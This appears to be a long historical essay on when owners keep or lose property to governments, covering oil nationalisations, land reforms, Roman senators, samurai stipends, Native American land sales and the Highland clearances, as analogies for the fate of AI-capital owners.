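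Venezuela's nationalisation of its oil industry doesn't fit this arithmetic easily. The government took about 50% of oil profits from 1943 to 1958 and as much as 94% in 1974, the year before it nationalised the industry, according to *Comment to “Oil Production in Latin America”*. With so little left to gain, nationalisation would have paid only if it caused very little disruption. But Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”*, reports that Venezuelan output fell by more than 40% between 1970 and 1980, while the output of OPEC, the exporters' cartel to which Venezuela belonged, grew by 14%. Nationalisation therefore looks like a bad bargain, although some of the fall came before the takeover, and a share of profits can't be compared directly with a share of barrels.

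Çakır Melek blames much of the decline on the loss of foreign experts. Foreigners made up 12% of the industry's workforce in 1957, about 2% when the state took over and less than 1% afterwards. More than 70% of them had a university education, while Venezuelans of the same age averaged less than three years of schooling. The state hired many Venezuelans to replace them and greatly increased drilling, but production didn't recover.

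The companies had also seen the takeover coming. In 1958 the government raised its share of profits by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. A 1971 law provided that all the companies' equipment would become the nation's when the existing concessions expired. An owner who expects to lose a field in a few years has reason to pump fast and stop looking for new oil. For years the companies extracted more than they added to reserves, and they drilled 53% fewer wells in 1975 than in 1971. In Çakır Melek's simulations, a sudden nationalisation would have cost Venezuela more at first but less in the long run. A government that plans to seize property is better off giving no warning, so owners can't count on having time to leave.

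Saudi Arabia is an example of a change of ownership that went well. AramcoWorld's *A Kingdom and a Company* recounts that the state acquired 25% of the American-owned oil company Aramco in 1973, later raised its stake to 60% and held all of it by 1980. The American partners continued to manage the fields, and foreigners still made up almost half of the workforce. Saudi output rose by 167% between 1970 and 1980, according to Çakır Melek's figures.

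The country also tried the other method. *Petromin* (Hertog 2008) describes the state company of that name, which the government founded in 1962 as a possible future replacement for Aramco. Petromin hired many people who seemed underqualified, and a number of its projects disappeared without a trace. The government later moved its refineries into a new company, which reportedly rented 600 Lexuses in a single deal and became effectively bankrupt. Fahd, first as crown prince and then as king, protected Aramco from this kind of politics, and Aramco finally absorbed what was left of its rival. Both companies belonged to the same state in the same decades, so neither the oil nor the country can explain the difference. Hertog also compares the major oil exporters of the developing world and finds no case in which a hostile takeover led to an efficient company free of political interference.

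Foreign companies still owned part of Aramco for most of the decade in which Saudi oil output grew so fast, and Aramco's staff like to say that the state bought the company commercially and didn't nationalise it. The case is therefore weak evidence about expropriation. It is better evidence that production can continue without the previous owners, because the American shareholders gave up all their shares and the oil kept flowing as long as the engineers stayed.

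Çakır Melek also finds that output per worker fell by 30% to 60%, relative to the United States, after takeovers in Algeria, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. This probably overstates what the rulers lost, because extra staff lower output per worker even if no oil is lost, and a government may see the added jobs as a benefit of the takeover. Algeria, for example, more than tripled its domestic oil workforce while production rose slightly.

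Venezuela lost its engineers, while Saudi Arabia lost only shareholders, who were easier to replace. This difference matters for Borretti's argument because a government that seizes an oil field along with the AI that does its engineering doesn't have to worry about engineers leaving. It would still risk losing that expertise if the AI ran on a foreign company's servers, because the company could cut off access within hours.

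### Landlords without friends in government

Landlords who lived on rent are a closer match for Borretti's idle shareholders. Their tenants did the ploughing and harvesting, so a change of owner need not have reduced the harvest. Landlords in many countries still kept their estates for centuries, even though rulers weighing only material gains and losses would have seized them almost everywhere.

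In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus uses data on land reform going back to 1900 and finds that dictatorships have redistributed land more often than democracies. This is surprising if poor voters are the main danger to the rich. Albertus argues that a large reform requires a split between the people who run the state and the landed elite, as well as courts and legislatures too weak to block it. A ruler who depends on landowners leaves them alone, but one who came to power without them can weaken a rival group by taking their land and win the loyalty of whoever receives it. In Peru, elected politicians had argued about land reform for years with modest results. The officers who seized power in 1968 under General Juan Velasco had few ties to the great landowning families, and they broke up the large estates.

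The reforms in East Asia after the Second World War fit this account fairly well. In Japan the pressure came from an American occupation that had no obligations to the landlords. A law of 1946 made absentee landlords sell all their farmland to the government, which resold it to the tenants. Resident landlords could keep only about one hectare of rented land in most of the country. Inflation then destroyed most of the value of the payments. South Korea capped holdings at three hectares and paid for the rest in bonds, which lost most of their value during the Korean War. Landlords in both countries ended up with so little for their land that the sales amounted to expropriation by the state.

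Taiwan allows a sharper comparison because the same party had governed mainland China. In 1930 the Chinese Nationalists passed a law limiting farm rents to 37.5% of the main crop, but they hardly enforced it on the mainland, where landlords were among their supporters. After losing the civil war, they withdrew to Taiwan, where they had few ties to the landlords. They enforced the same limit there in 1949, and in 1953 they made landlords sell most of their rented land. Taiwan's rice harvest kept rising through the 1950s. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Nationalists had just lost a war to communists who promised land to the peasants, and American advisers were also pressing for reform.

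Borretti says the disagreement centres on political power, and that the rich have less of it than people think. The history of land reform suggests that this depends on their relationship with the government. Landlords had never been necessary to farming, and they lost their land when the government also stopped needing them or they became dangerous to it. AI billionaires may likewise be quite safe while their friends run the country and lose that safety when their friends lose power.

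The tenants' gains also depended on politics. Governments in all three places wanted peasants' support against communism, and South Korea and Taiwan also needed soldiers. A state that needed neither its people's support nor soldiers could seize the machines and keep the income.

### What survived the Mexican Revolution

Mexico is the best evidence that property can survive without a strong state or impartial courts. *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, covers 1876 to 1929, including the dictatorship of Porfirio Díaz, his fall in 1911, most of a decade of civil war and the unstable governments that followed. Most large manufacturers kept their factories, even though rulers who might not last the year had good reason to seize what they could. Investment picked up soon after the worst of the fighting, and oil production rose from about 12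 million barrels in 1911 to more than 190 million in 1921.

Haber, Razo and Maurer argue that Mexican governments protected particular owners, never property in general. These owners shared their profits with politicians, generals and local strongmen, who would lose money if the government robbed the owners and could cause serious trouble. The government's promise to protect an owner was therefore credible even though no court could enforce it. The armed factions of the revolution also had reasons to leave mines and oil wells alone. They needed the tax revenue, and they couldn't run the wells themselves.

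Mexico's banks did much worse than its oil companies. In 1916 the revolutionary leader Venustiano Carranza began to take the banks' reserves of gold and silver, which were worth as much to him as to them. He could spend the coins without bankers, whereas an oil well was worth very little to a general without engineers to run it. An automated factory that worked for whoever seized it would be more like the coins than the oil wells.

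Sharing profits might still protect such a factory. Its owners could give shares to the army's commanders, who would then lose money if the factory were seized. The owners would give up part of their income, perhaps a growing part, because the commanders could always ask for more. This protection is also available mainly to large owners. A retired teacher with a few thousand dollars in an index fund has nothing a general would want, although she might benefit if he held the same fund.

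### What could still hold a government back

Foreign suppliers can make a seizure expensive, but they can lose that power suddenly, as they did in oil. Stephen Kobrin's *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (1985) describes how the oil companies cut Mexico off from international markets after it nationalised in 1938, and did the same to Iran after 1951. This deterred other governments from nationalising. Then North African states nationalised in 1971, and the companies' sanctions no longer worked. Mahdavi's statistics for 1945 to 2005 show that countries nationalised in waves, apparently because each takeover made retaliation against the next one less likely. By 1980 state companies were producing and marketing well over half of the crude oil for sale, according to *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s*. It concludes that control over the reserves had proved more powerful than private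 control over technology, management and capital.

The most advanced AI chips come from a supply chain of a handful of companies, mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. If a country outside that chain seized a foreign company's data centre, it might be unable to replace the chips when they wore out, which would put it in roughly Iran's position in 1951. The governments that host the chip makers are less at risk of being cut off. Both oil boycotts came from companies defending their own property. A chip maker has much less reason to punish a government for seizing its own citizens' property, provided the government pays for its chips.

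The need for new investment is probably a stronger restraint for now. An oil field can last for decades, but if AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, as in Albrecht's example, a seized data centre would be worth about a third of its original value after three years. A government that wanted to keep up would soon need money and expertise for another one, and would have to seek them from investors who had just seen it seize other investors' property. This restraint weakens as AI takes over designing and building data centres. It would disappear if the state could use the output of the seized machines to build better ones without help from private owners.

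Rivalry between states can protect owners or endanger them. Olson observes that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even when the democracies already have plenty of it and offer only modest returns. If a government seizes data centres, their owners may build the next ones in a rival country, which could badly weaken the government in a race for military power. But in Borretti's story the threat of war sets off the seizure, because a frightened government wants direct control over production at once. Rivalry is likely to protect owners only as long as private investors can expand capacity faster than the state could.

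That leaves the cost of the conflict. Mahdavi notes that a leader gains less from a seizure if he has to share the proceeds with a party, a legislature and several ministries. Courts can also delay him, and officials may refuse to carry out the order. But with *s* close to 1 and taxes at 40%, these costs would have to exceed half of the output to make the seizure unprofitable, at least for a government that expects to stay in power for long. Legal challenges alone seldom cost a government that much. The risk of an armed uprising or a coup can, but many rulers have seized property from rich owners who had no soldiers to resist them.

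## What happened to owners who lost control of armed force

Owners without their own soldiers depend on whoever commands the soldiers. Western Roman senators were in that position for centuries, and Japan's samurai and the Native American nations entered it during the nineteenth century. All had claims that the law of the time recognised. Some lost everything at once, some got a kind of pension, and some signed their property away for a small part of its value.

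### Roman senators and other people's soldiers

*Against the permanent underclass*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, answers people who hope to get rich before everyone without capital falls into a permanent underclass. It uses the Roman senators to argue that money made from AI won't keep anyone safe. In the essay's account, the senators won their struggle with the classes below them. Their slave-worked estates outcompeted free smallholders, many of whom became indebted tenants. Diocletian, who became emperor in 284, made occupations hereditary, and under Constantine the law tied many tenants to land they didn't own. But the senators relied on soldiers from outside their own class, and later from outside the empire, to protect them and enforce this order. Those soldiers eventually replaced them, and by the eighth century the senators no longer ruled any part of the old western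 empire. The essay compares AI to those soldiers.

Roman senators lost control of the army gradually. Under the Republic they had commanded it themselves, but from about 260 the emperors gave the legions to professional officers. In 397, when the government wanted recruits from the senators' estates for a war in Africa, the senators got permission to pay gold instead. They could easily afford it. The fifth-century historian Olympiodorus wrote that the richest Roman households received 4,000 pounds of gold a year, besides farm produce. When the Gothic commander Alaric besieged Rome in 408, he agreed to leave for 5,000 pounds of gold, equal to fifteen months of one such household's gold income, plus silver, silk and pepper. He came back and sacked the city in 410.

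Still, more than two hundred years passed between the senators' loss of the legions and the fall of the last emperor in Italy in 476, and the richest of them stayed enormously rich for most of that time. The army probably needed them, because it was paid from land taxes, much of which landlords collected from their own tenants. An emperor who ruined the landlords would have had trouble paying his troops.

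In the essay's other Roman example, owners lost their property much faster. In 82 BC the general Sulla won a civil war and began his proscriptions, public lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The state took the victims' property and auctioned it. Cicero, who defended the son of one victim in court, said the family's farms were worth six million sesterces and that one of Sulla's freedmen had bought them for two thousand. Plutarch tells of a man with no interest in politics who found his name on the list and blamed his country estate. The essay concludes that visible wealth makes people targets for expropriation when a new ruler feels insecure. It predicts that any small group that wins control of advanced AI would act in much the same way, because the group's obvious next step would be to shut down everyone else's AI.

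The proscriptions are good evidence that a rich person can lose everything in a day, but not that the rich disappear as a class when a general takes power. Sulla, himself a senator, roughly doubled the size of the Senate and gave it back control of the courts. Supporters such as Crassus made fortunes at the auctions, and most of the property went to other rich Romans or to Sulla's veterans. Owners' fates depended on whether they had a friend among the victors, as they did for the landlords of Peru and Taiwan two thousand years later.

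### What the end of the western empire cost its landowners

In the fifth century, what happened to landowners depended heavily on where their land was. In Africa, the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, and their king Geiseric took large estates around the city for his family and followers. They also turned the fleet that carried African grain to Rome into a navy, which immediately changed relations with the capital, according to Times Higher Education's *A peasantry in search of a lord and protector*. In Britain, the rich lost nearly everything that had made them Roman, including their villas and towns.

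Italy's senators did well at first. The writer David Frum notes that the Germanic kings kept many Roman forms of government and that the Senate went on meeting in Rome for two generations after the last western emperor. The worst damage came after 535, when the eastern Roman emperor Justinian sent an army to restore Roman rule and fought the Goths for nearly twenty years. That war ruined many of the senators, and the Lombards invaded soon afterwards.

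Before that war, the new kings had to reward their soldiers, and historians disagree about where the rewards came from. An older view was that landowners handed over a third or more of their estates. In 1980 the historian Walter Goffart argued that the soldiers mostly received a share of the land tax. A senator would have kept title to his land and paid the same amount as before, but to a different person. Goffart's critics reply that several of the texts plainly refer to land. Astarita (2007), in *Construcción histórica y construcción historiográfica de la temprana Edad Media*, argues that the kings established themselves on former state land and granted districts to some of their followers.

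If Goffart or Astarita is right, the new rulers began by taking the state's assets and left most private estates alone. That would help explain why many landowners accepted the new rulers. It would also have endangered the landowners later, because a government that has given away its tax receipts can't pay many judges or guards.

In Gaul, many of the old families moved into the Church. Sidonius Apollinaris, whose father-in-law had briefly been emperor, was prefect of Rome in 468 and bishop of Clermont a few years later. A century afterwards, Bishop Gregory of Tours, who also came from a senatorial family, wrote that all but five of his predecessors at Tours had been his relatives. A bishop controlled the income from church land, which a king usually had more reason to leave alone than a layman's estate. The essay counts this as absorption into the new order, which seems fair, but families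 that went from running provinces to running bishoprics had kept a good deal of their position.

Chris Wickham, who has compared these regions in detail, finds that aristocrats after the fall of Rome were generally poorer than their Roman predecessors, except in France and Syria. A review of his book *Framing the Early Middle Ages* in Reviews in History adds that they held land over smaller areas and took up fighting themselves. Those who stayed powerful were mostly landowners who had come to command armed men.

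Wickham found that peasants did fairly well after the empire fell, because systematic taxation weakened and landlords had trouble controlling them. Aristocrats reimposed their power only towards the end of the period, around 800. This fits badly with the essay's claim that the senators created a permanent underclass and then vanished. In much of the west, at least, the underclass wasn't continuous, and ordinary people gained when both the state and the landlords lost the means to coerce them. This is little comfort to people who live on wages, because office workers who lose their jobs to machines don't get the machines, whereas peasants whose landlords had fled still had the fields and knew how to work them.

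### The samurai and their bonds

Most samurai did not own land. Their lords paid them hereditary stipends in rice, out of the peasants' taxes, in return for military service. Samurai and their families were five or six percent of a population of about thirty million, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* reports that the stipends made up more than half of a typical domain's spending.

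In 1868 a new government, led mostly by samurai from four domains, overthrew the shogun. It abolished the domains in 1871 and took over their obligations, including the samurai's stipends. In 1873 it introduced conscription so that it could replace samurai soldiers with commoners. That year it also decided to tax the stipends at rates of up to 35% and spend the revenue on the army.

The government then turned the stipends into bonds, but much of the loss came earlier. By January 1870 the shogun's former retainers had lost about 82% of their stipends. Across all the domains, samurai other than the lords had lost 44% by 1871. From the end of 1873 the government offered to buy out the remaining stipends, at first only the smaller ones and for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. About 95,000 samurai applied. Many were so poor that they spent the money on living costs at once, and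 the government stopped the scheme in 1875. In August 1876 it required everyone who still had a stipend to exchange it for bonds.

The face value of each bond was a multiple of the yearly stipend, and smaller stipends got a higher multiple and a higher interest rate. A samurai with 30 yen a year might get fourteen years' worth, a bond for 420 yen, at 7%. It would pay 29.4 yen a year, or 98% of the old income. A great lord with 100,000 yen a year might get five years' worth at 5%, which would pay 25,000 yen a year. The last column of Nakamura's figures below compares the interest with the stipend after tax.

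| Yearly stipend | Recipients | Interest rate | Average bond | Interest, compared with the stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 519 | 5% | 60,527 yen | 34–44% |
| 100 yen or more | 15,377 | 6% | 1,628 yen | 46–74% |
| 10 yen or more | 262,317 | 7% | 415 yen | 88–98% |

Another 35,304 people held stipends that could be sold. They received ten years' worth of stipend at 10% interest, so the yearly interest equalled the full yearly stipend.

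Poorer samurai got little from the bonds, even on terms that look generous, because their stipends were already tiny by then. The average 7% bond paid 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a navvy earned 24 sen a day and a family at the bottom of society needed at least 100 yen a year. The great lords lost a larger share but were still very rich. In 1869 the government had set their personal incomes at a tenth of their domains' revenue, which was a rise for many, while telling the domains to cut their retainers' pay. Later, 67 lords got more than 100,000 yen each in bonds. Former lords and court nobles also put bonds into a bank of their own, which lent to the government and paid dividends of 10–12%. Fewer than one samurai in ten bought shares in any of the new national banks.

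Nakamura finds that the total interest on the bonds was more than 60% below what the stipends were worth in 1869, and calls this close to cancellation without compensation. That seems a little harsh, since the state was still paying about 40% for a service it no longer wanted. But losses varied widely around the average, and a samurai whose stipend had already fallen by nine tenths would probably not have seen the bond as a pension.

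Saigō Takamori led the largest rebellion of the period, in Kagoshima in 1877. As a minister in 1872, he had enthusiastically supported a plan to cut samurai stipends by a third and buy out the rest. The conscript army, helped by police units full of former samurai, defeated the rebellion within the year. Samurai Archives reports that many scholars see the loss of stipends, together with other privileges, as the main cause of the samurai revolts. Kagoshima doesn't fit this perfectly, because 92% of the bonds paying 10% interest went there. Many of its samurai had better terms than anyone else in the country, and some of them still fought. They had also lost their swords, their rank and any say in a government their own domain had helped create.

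The government won the war, but inflation afterwards pushed down the price of the bonds, so samurai who had stayed at home lost money too. A former owner who holds state bonds still has a claim that the same state can weaken without passing a law against anyone.

Few people thought that samurai deserved to be paid for ever. According to the law of 1876, the stipends had had no basis since 1867, when the bond between lord and retainer ended. Some samurai agreed. Abei Iwane, from a domain that had fought against the new government, complained to his governor in 1874 that officials wouldn't let him give up his stipend. He held that anyone who lives on unearned income for a day deprives someone else of a day's labour. Only 10–20% of the samurai in his area were willing to do the same. But a government could use a similar argument, Borretti's remark that the owners of automated firms contribute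 nothing to production, to justify a buyout on poor terms.

### Buying land from people who could no longer refuse

The Native American nations began with land, recognised rights to it and considerable armed force. Between the early seventeenth century and the end of the nineteenth, they lost nearly all of the land, much of it through signed sales. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) offers an economic model of how this happened. Each side compares what it could get by fighting with what it could get by bargaining, so the choice depends on the relative costs of the two (*Raiding and Trading in the American West*, The American Conservative).

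In a simplified example, a tract is worth $100,000 to both a tribe and the United States, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them $20,000. Each side can expect $30,000 from fighting, so the tribe won't sell for less than that, and the United States will pay up to $70,000 to get the land peacefully. If the American chance of victory rises to 95% and the American cost falls to $5,000, fighting is worth $90,000 to the United States, so it will pay at most $10,000. The tribe would then expect to lose $15,000 by fighting, so it is better off accepting almost any offer.

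In this arithmetic, a stronger army makes purchases cheaper, but both sides still prefer a sale to a war. Battles could become more common if the two sides disagreed about the odds. If the tribe believed it had a 40% chance of winning, it would hold out for $20,000, and no price would suit both sides. Or the people who wanted the war might not be the ones paying for it, which is Anderson and McChesney's argument about the army. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. After that, they could lobby for federal troops, whose officers won promotion through battles.

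The counts of treaties and battles roughly follow this pattern. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a summary of Anderson and McChesney's work quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The historian Robert Wooster puts the army's strength at under 4,000 in 1794, just over 7,000 in 1834 and about 28,000 in 1874. An old report reproduced by AccessGenealogy lists 1,065 actions between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891, or about 40 a year.

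The end of the treaties is weaker evidence than it seems, because Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871 and the government went on acquiring land through other kinds of agreement, statutes and presidential orders. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the wording of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. Their terms became harsher in the 1820s, and the change of procedure in 1871 made little difference. The standing army of the Mexican War came twenty years too late to have caused the shift in the 1820s. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains instead cites population, which favoured the Americans after 1812 and made the land trade a buyer's market. Probably the terms followed the overall balance of power, while the number of battles depended more on who had to do the fighting.

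Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested directly whether military strength affected land prices and concluded that the government used its strength to pay less. In 1804 a Sac and Fox delegation came to St. Louis to prevent retaliation for the killing of three squatters. Governor William Henry Harrison pressed them into signing away 3.6 million acres for $2,234.50 in goods and another $1,000 worth a year. A federal commission decided in 1973 that this came to half a cent an acre and that the part west of the Mississippi had been worth 60 cents an acre, more than 100 times as much, as Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) recounts.

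Law as well as force kept down the price of Indian land. A law of 1790 made private purchases invalid, so a nation that wanted to sell had only one lawful buyer. A single buyer pays less than competing buyers would, even without using force. The rule also protected tribes from swindlers, but it was one of several ways in which law made the transfer of land easier.

Banner (2009), in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, argues that the balance of power at each time and place decided the deals in which Indians gave up land, and that neither simple force nor simple consent describes them. Early colonists bought land because they were too weak to seize it and because France was competing for the tribes' friendship. After independence, the United States declared that tribes that had sided with Britain had forfeited their land. This led to expensive wars, and by the 1790s the government was buying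 again. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that Indians had a right to occupy their land but did not fully own it, yet the purchases continued through the forced removals of the 1830s and beyond.

Eric Foner, reviewing Banner's book in the London Review of Books (2006), objects that Banner plays down conquest. In 1794 General Anthony Wayne defeated an alliance of tribes at Fallen Timbers, and a treaty then transferred most of Ohio and Indiana for a fee. Foner asks whether that was purchase or conquest, and thinks the signing ceremonies after such victories were closer to a charade. He and Banner don't differ much on the facts. The documents were still useful to settlers, who wanted titles that would hold up against other settlers, and to the government, which wanted to sell land in an orderly way, but they did very little for the tribes that sold the land.

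Native nations had even less protection where the government wanted their land badly enough. In 1851 and 1852 federal agents signed eighteen treaties in which California nations gave up most of their land in return for reservations. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the reservations as well. In 1874 a presidential order took more than 12 million acres in Montana from the Blackfeet and their neighbours without payment. A court found in 1935 that the land had been worth 50 cents an acre, but it deducted what the government had spent on the tribes, including on sending their children to boarding schools, which left them about 5 cents an acre.

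In total, though, the United States paid more than historians used to think. For decades they repeated the lawyer Felix Cohen's estimate that the tribes of the Louisiana Purchase had received about $300 million. Lee (2017), in *Accounting for Conquest*, finds no discernible method behind Cohen's numbers, which Anderson and McChesney also cite, and counts actual payments of over $2.6 billion between 1804 and 2012. Nearly a quarter of that money came from settlements since the 1990s, which covered about 1% of the land. Lee's dissertation, *Louisiana Purchases*, also calculates that the conquest of Indian country took about 12 cents of every dollar the federal government spent between 1790 and 1890. Taking the land was therefore expensive for the country as a whole but cheap for the settlers who got the farms, because other taxpayers covered most of the cost.

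### Why some owners got paid

Japan offers an unusually clean comparison, because its new government also had to decide what to do about the old domains' debts. The domains owed foreigners 4 million yen, and the government negotiated and paid 3.45 million in cash. It quietly let the domains repay about 3.7 million yen to farmers who had paid taxes in advance, because it feared armed uprisings otherwise. The big moneylenders of Osaka had no warships to back their claims and could not raise villages in revolt. The government cancelled more than half of the domestic debt outright and gave bonds for much of the rest. By January 1875, some of these bonds traded at 16% of face value and others at 54%. Nakamura estimates that the lenders lost about 80% overall, and many of the largest went bankrupt. The domains had once depended on these lenders but had since learned to cover their deficits by printing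 paper money.

All these creditors had valid claims on the same debtors, and what they recovered depended largely on how much trouble they could cause. The samurai fit this pattern up to a point. Their stipends shrank in stages from 1868, and the government forced through the final exchange only after it had conscripts. It had considered a settlement in 1872 and 1873 but held back while its leaders were divided. The samurai might have got much better terms if they had bargained together in 1869, but those from different domains had just been fighting each other and were in no position to try.

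How property is taken also affects what its former owners can do later. Sulla's victims had nothing to show a court, and the new owners of their land had every reason to oppose restitution. Samurai had bonds, which gave them some stake in the government's survival and may have kept many of them out of the revolt. The Sac and Fox had a treaty, which their descendants used to win nearly $2 million in 1973, though without interest for the 169 years since the treaty. In 1980 the Sioux won $106 million for the Black Hills, which their ancestors had signed away under threat of starvation, but they refused the money because they wanted the land.

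A government that wanted control of AI companies could use any of these methods. Shareholders tend to worry about the sudden ones, but a forced sale may be more likely in a country that cares about following legal procedure. The government could ban sales to foreigners, make itself the only permitted buyer and wait for the price to fall, and every share transfer would be legally valid. Large owners might still negotiate terms like those of the Japanese lords if they settled early, while the state needed their engineers or their cooperation. Small shareholders would be closer to the position of the ordinary samurai, but would not have the samurai's weapons.

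## What happened to people whose work or military service was no longer needed

The senators and the samurai had estates and stipends that the law recognised, at least for a time. Most people in history have had weaker claims, such as a customary right to farm a particular field or an expectation that their lord would feed them in a bad year. Lords often honoured such claims because they got something in return, which in the Scottish Highlands was soldiers.

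### How Highland tenants lost their land

Until the middle of the eighteenth century, a Highland chief's power depended largely on how many men would fight for him. Adam Smith writes in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book III, Chapter 4) that Cameron of Lochiel's rents never exceeded £500 a year, yet in 1745 he took 800 of his own people into the Jacobite rebellion, which aimed to put the Stuarts back on the British throne. Land that fed a family commonly rented for a few shillings, a sheep or a lamb. Smith regards these low rents as a way for a chief to feed his followers in their own homes. The tenants had to obey the chief because he could evict them at any time, so in effect he gave up rent in return for soldiers.

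Clan members believed they had a permanent right, called *dùthchas* in Gaelic, to rent land in the clan's territory. *Scottish Highland Clearances (c. 1750–1860)* notes that Scots law never recognised this right. According to the historian Tom Devine (1987), most small tenants had no lease and held their land from year to year. On some estates a third to a half of the people were sub-tenants, who paid the owner no rent directly and had even less protection. A landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to evict any of them. The families had farmed the land for generations, but because they did not legally own it, they had only as much control over it as the chief had reason to allow.

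The government's army crushed the rebellion at Culloden in 1746 and ended the chiefs' private wars. From then on, a chief could think of land mainly as a source of income, and sheep brought in more than tenants. On the Strathy estate in the far north, eighteen families paid £185 a year for part of a valley until a sheep farmer replaced them and paid £400. Keeping the families would have made sense only if each was worth about another £12 a year to the landlord. Before 1746, a chief who needed fighters might well have thought their military service was worth that much.

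The best-known clearances took place on the Countess of Sutherland's estate, which covered some 1.5 million acres, according to Undiscovered Scotland. The county had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820. Farmers of the time reckoned on one shepherd for every 600 sheep, so the 1820 flock needed only about 220. Devine estimates that the estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people from the inland valleys to the coast between about 1810 and 1825. Undiscovered Scotland gives 15,000 for a shorter period, but Devine's lower figure seems safer. The estate's managers settled these people in fishing and small industrial communities rather than simply expelling them, but in the longer run the population fell quickly. The historian Eric Richards describes the trial of Patrick Sellar, the countess's estate manager and himself a sheep farmer, on charges including culpable homicide over the evictions of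 1812 to 1814. The court acquitted him.

Devine gives more weight to the growing demand from British towns for Highland goods than to Culloden. The state had been extending its power over the Highlands since the early seventeenth century, and major changes in farming began two decades or more after the battle. Smith also blames commerce. A lord with nothing to buy spent his surplus on feeding people. Once merchants offered him luxuries, he would give up the upkeep of a thousand men for a pair of diamond buckles, so he dismissed his retainers and then the "unnecessary mouths" among his tenants. These explanations are compatible with the military one. The end of clan warfare removed the main reason to keep the tenants, and the price of wool and meat later gave landlords a reason to remove them. So a group may keep its claims for decades after it stops being useful, until someone finds a better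 use for what it holds.

The same change that took land from unneeded tenants gave the farmers who stayed more security than their grandparents had. Smith explains that landlords wanted higher rents than the land could yet support, and that farmers would pay them only if they could count on keeping the land long enough to profit from improving it. Landlords therefore granted long leases.

### Soldiers, seaweed and the Crofters Act

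Highlanders' military service became valuable again during the wars with France. Landlords raised regiments for the British army by promising land to men who enlisted. In August 1800 the 93rd Regiment mustered in Strathnaver, a valley on the Sutherland estate, and within twenty years the estate had cleared most of the valley for sheep. Devine notes that people on several estates believed their recent service had earned them secure possession of their land. But the men had already served, so they had nothing left to withhold when the landlord broke his promise.

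On the west coast and in the islands, landlords for a time wanted more people because they needed workers to gather seaweed and burn it into kelp, an alkali used for making soap and glass. By 1815 the industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people. Landlords divided the old shared farms into small plots, called crofts, for these workers, and pressed for an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. Then the chemical industry and the end of the salt duty ruined the kelp trade, while the population kept growing. From about 1840 many landlords evicted their tenants and offered to pay their passage to North America or Australia. During the potato famine of 1846 to 1856, landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people to leave.

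The kelp case is better evidence than the military case because the value of the tenants' labour rose and fell while the law stayed the same and they still had no leases. Landlords tried to keep the workers when kelp was profitable and to get rid of them when it wasn't. The famine complicates the comparison, since landlords also feared having to feed the destitute, but they had that fear because the tenants had become a cost.

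The Crofters Act of 1886 gave the remaining crofters secure possession, although their economic value had not recovered. Devine attributes the act partly to public sympathy, which had grown after newspapers publicised the evictions of the 1850s. Many crofters had also gained the vote shortly before. The act is evidence that people can win legal protection without being useful to landlords, though it came too late for most of those who had lost their farms.

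### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

European states began to need far more soldiers during the last big clearances. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. The average army at war grew from about 180,000 men, or 1.6% of the population, in the eighteenth century to about 2.8 million, or 3.4%, in the twentieth.

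The study attributes the growth mainly to railways. An army used to live off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways could carry the men and their food. The study compared each country with itself over time and found that wartime armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, and that the share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, made no significant difference across the thirteen powers. After 1970, when precise missiles became practical, the share under arms fell back to roughly its level before 1859. This last result is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since then.

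To fill such armies, governments had to call up people from every class. Most early systems of conscription had given the rich some way to avoid service. In Napoleon's France, for example, a rich man could pay a substitute to serve for him. Governments mostly ended these exemptions in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many people thought that when poor men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay for the war. In the United States the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, fell to 25% by 1925 and reached 94% in 1944.

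Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mobilisation for mass warfare did much to produce progressive taxes, which take a larger share from the rich. Their paper *Democracy, War, and Wealth* compares this with the usual explanation, that poor people got the vote and used it to tax the rich. It uses data on inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, and finds that mass warfare mattered more than the arrival of electoral democracy, according to a summary by Good Authority. *Taxation as Compensation*, the New Rambler's review of their book *Taxing the Rich*, reports that in 1900 the top rate of income tax was on average lower in the rich countries where all men could vote than in those where they couldn't. Top rates also did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote.

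Ten years may be too short a test, since parties need time to organise and new voters need time to learn what they can demand. Governments at war also need money urgently, and may tax the rich because they have it, regardless of views about fairness. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised the burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Owners who received nearly all of a country's income would presumably have those resources.

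Governments may have taxed the rich because they feared that conscripts would otherwise refuse to fight, in which case the soldiers had bargaining power. Scheve and Stasavage put more emphasis on the argument that, in fairness, the rich owed something to the people whom the state had sent to the trenches. An army of autonomous weapons would remove both reasons for taxing the rich, because the government would need few soldiers and few people could say that they had risked their lives for the state.

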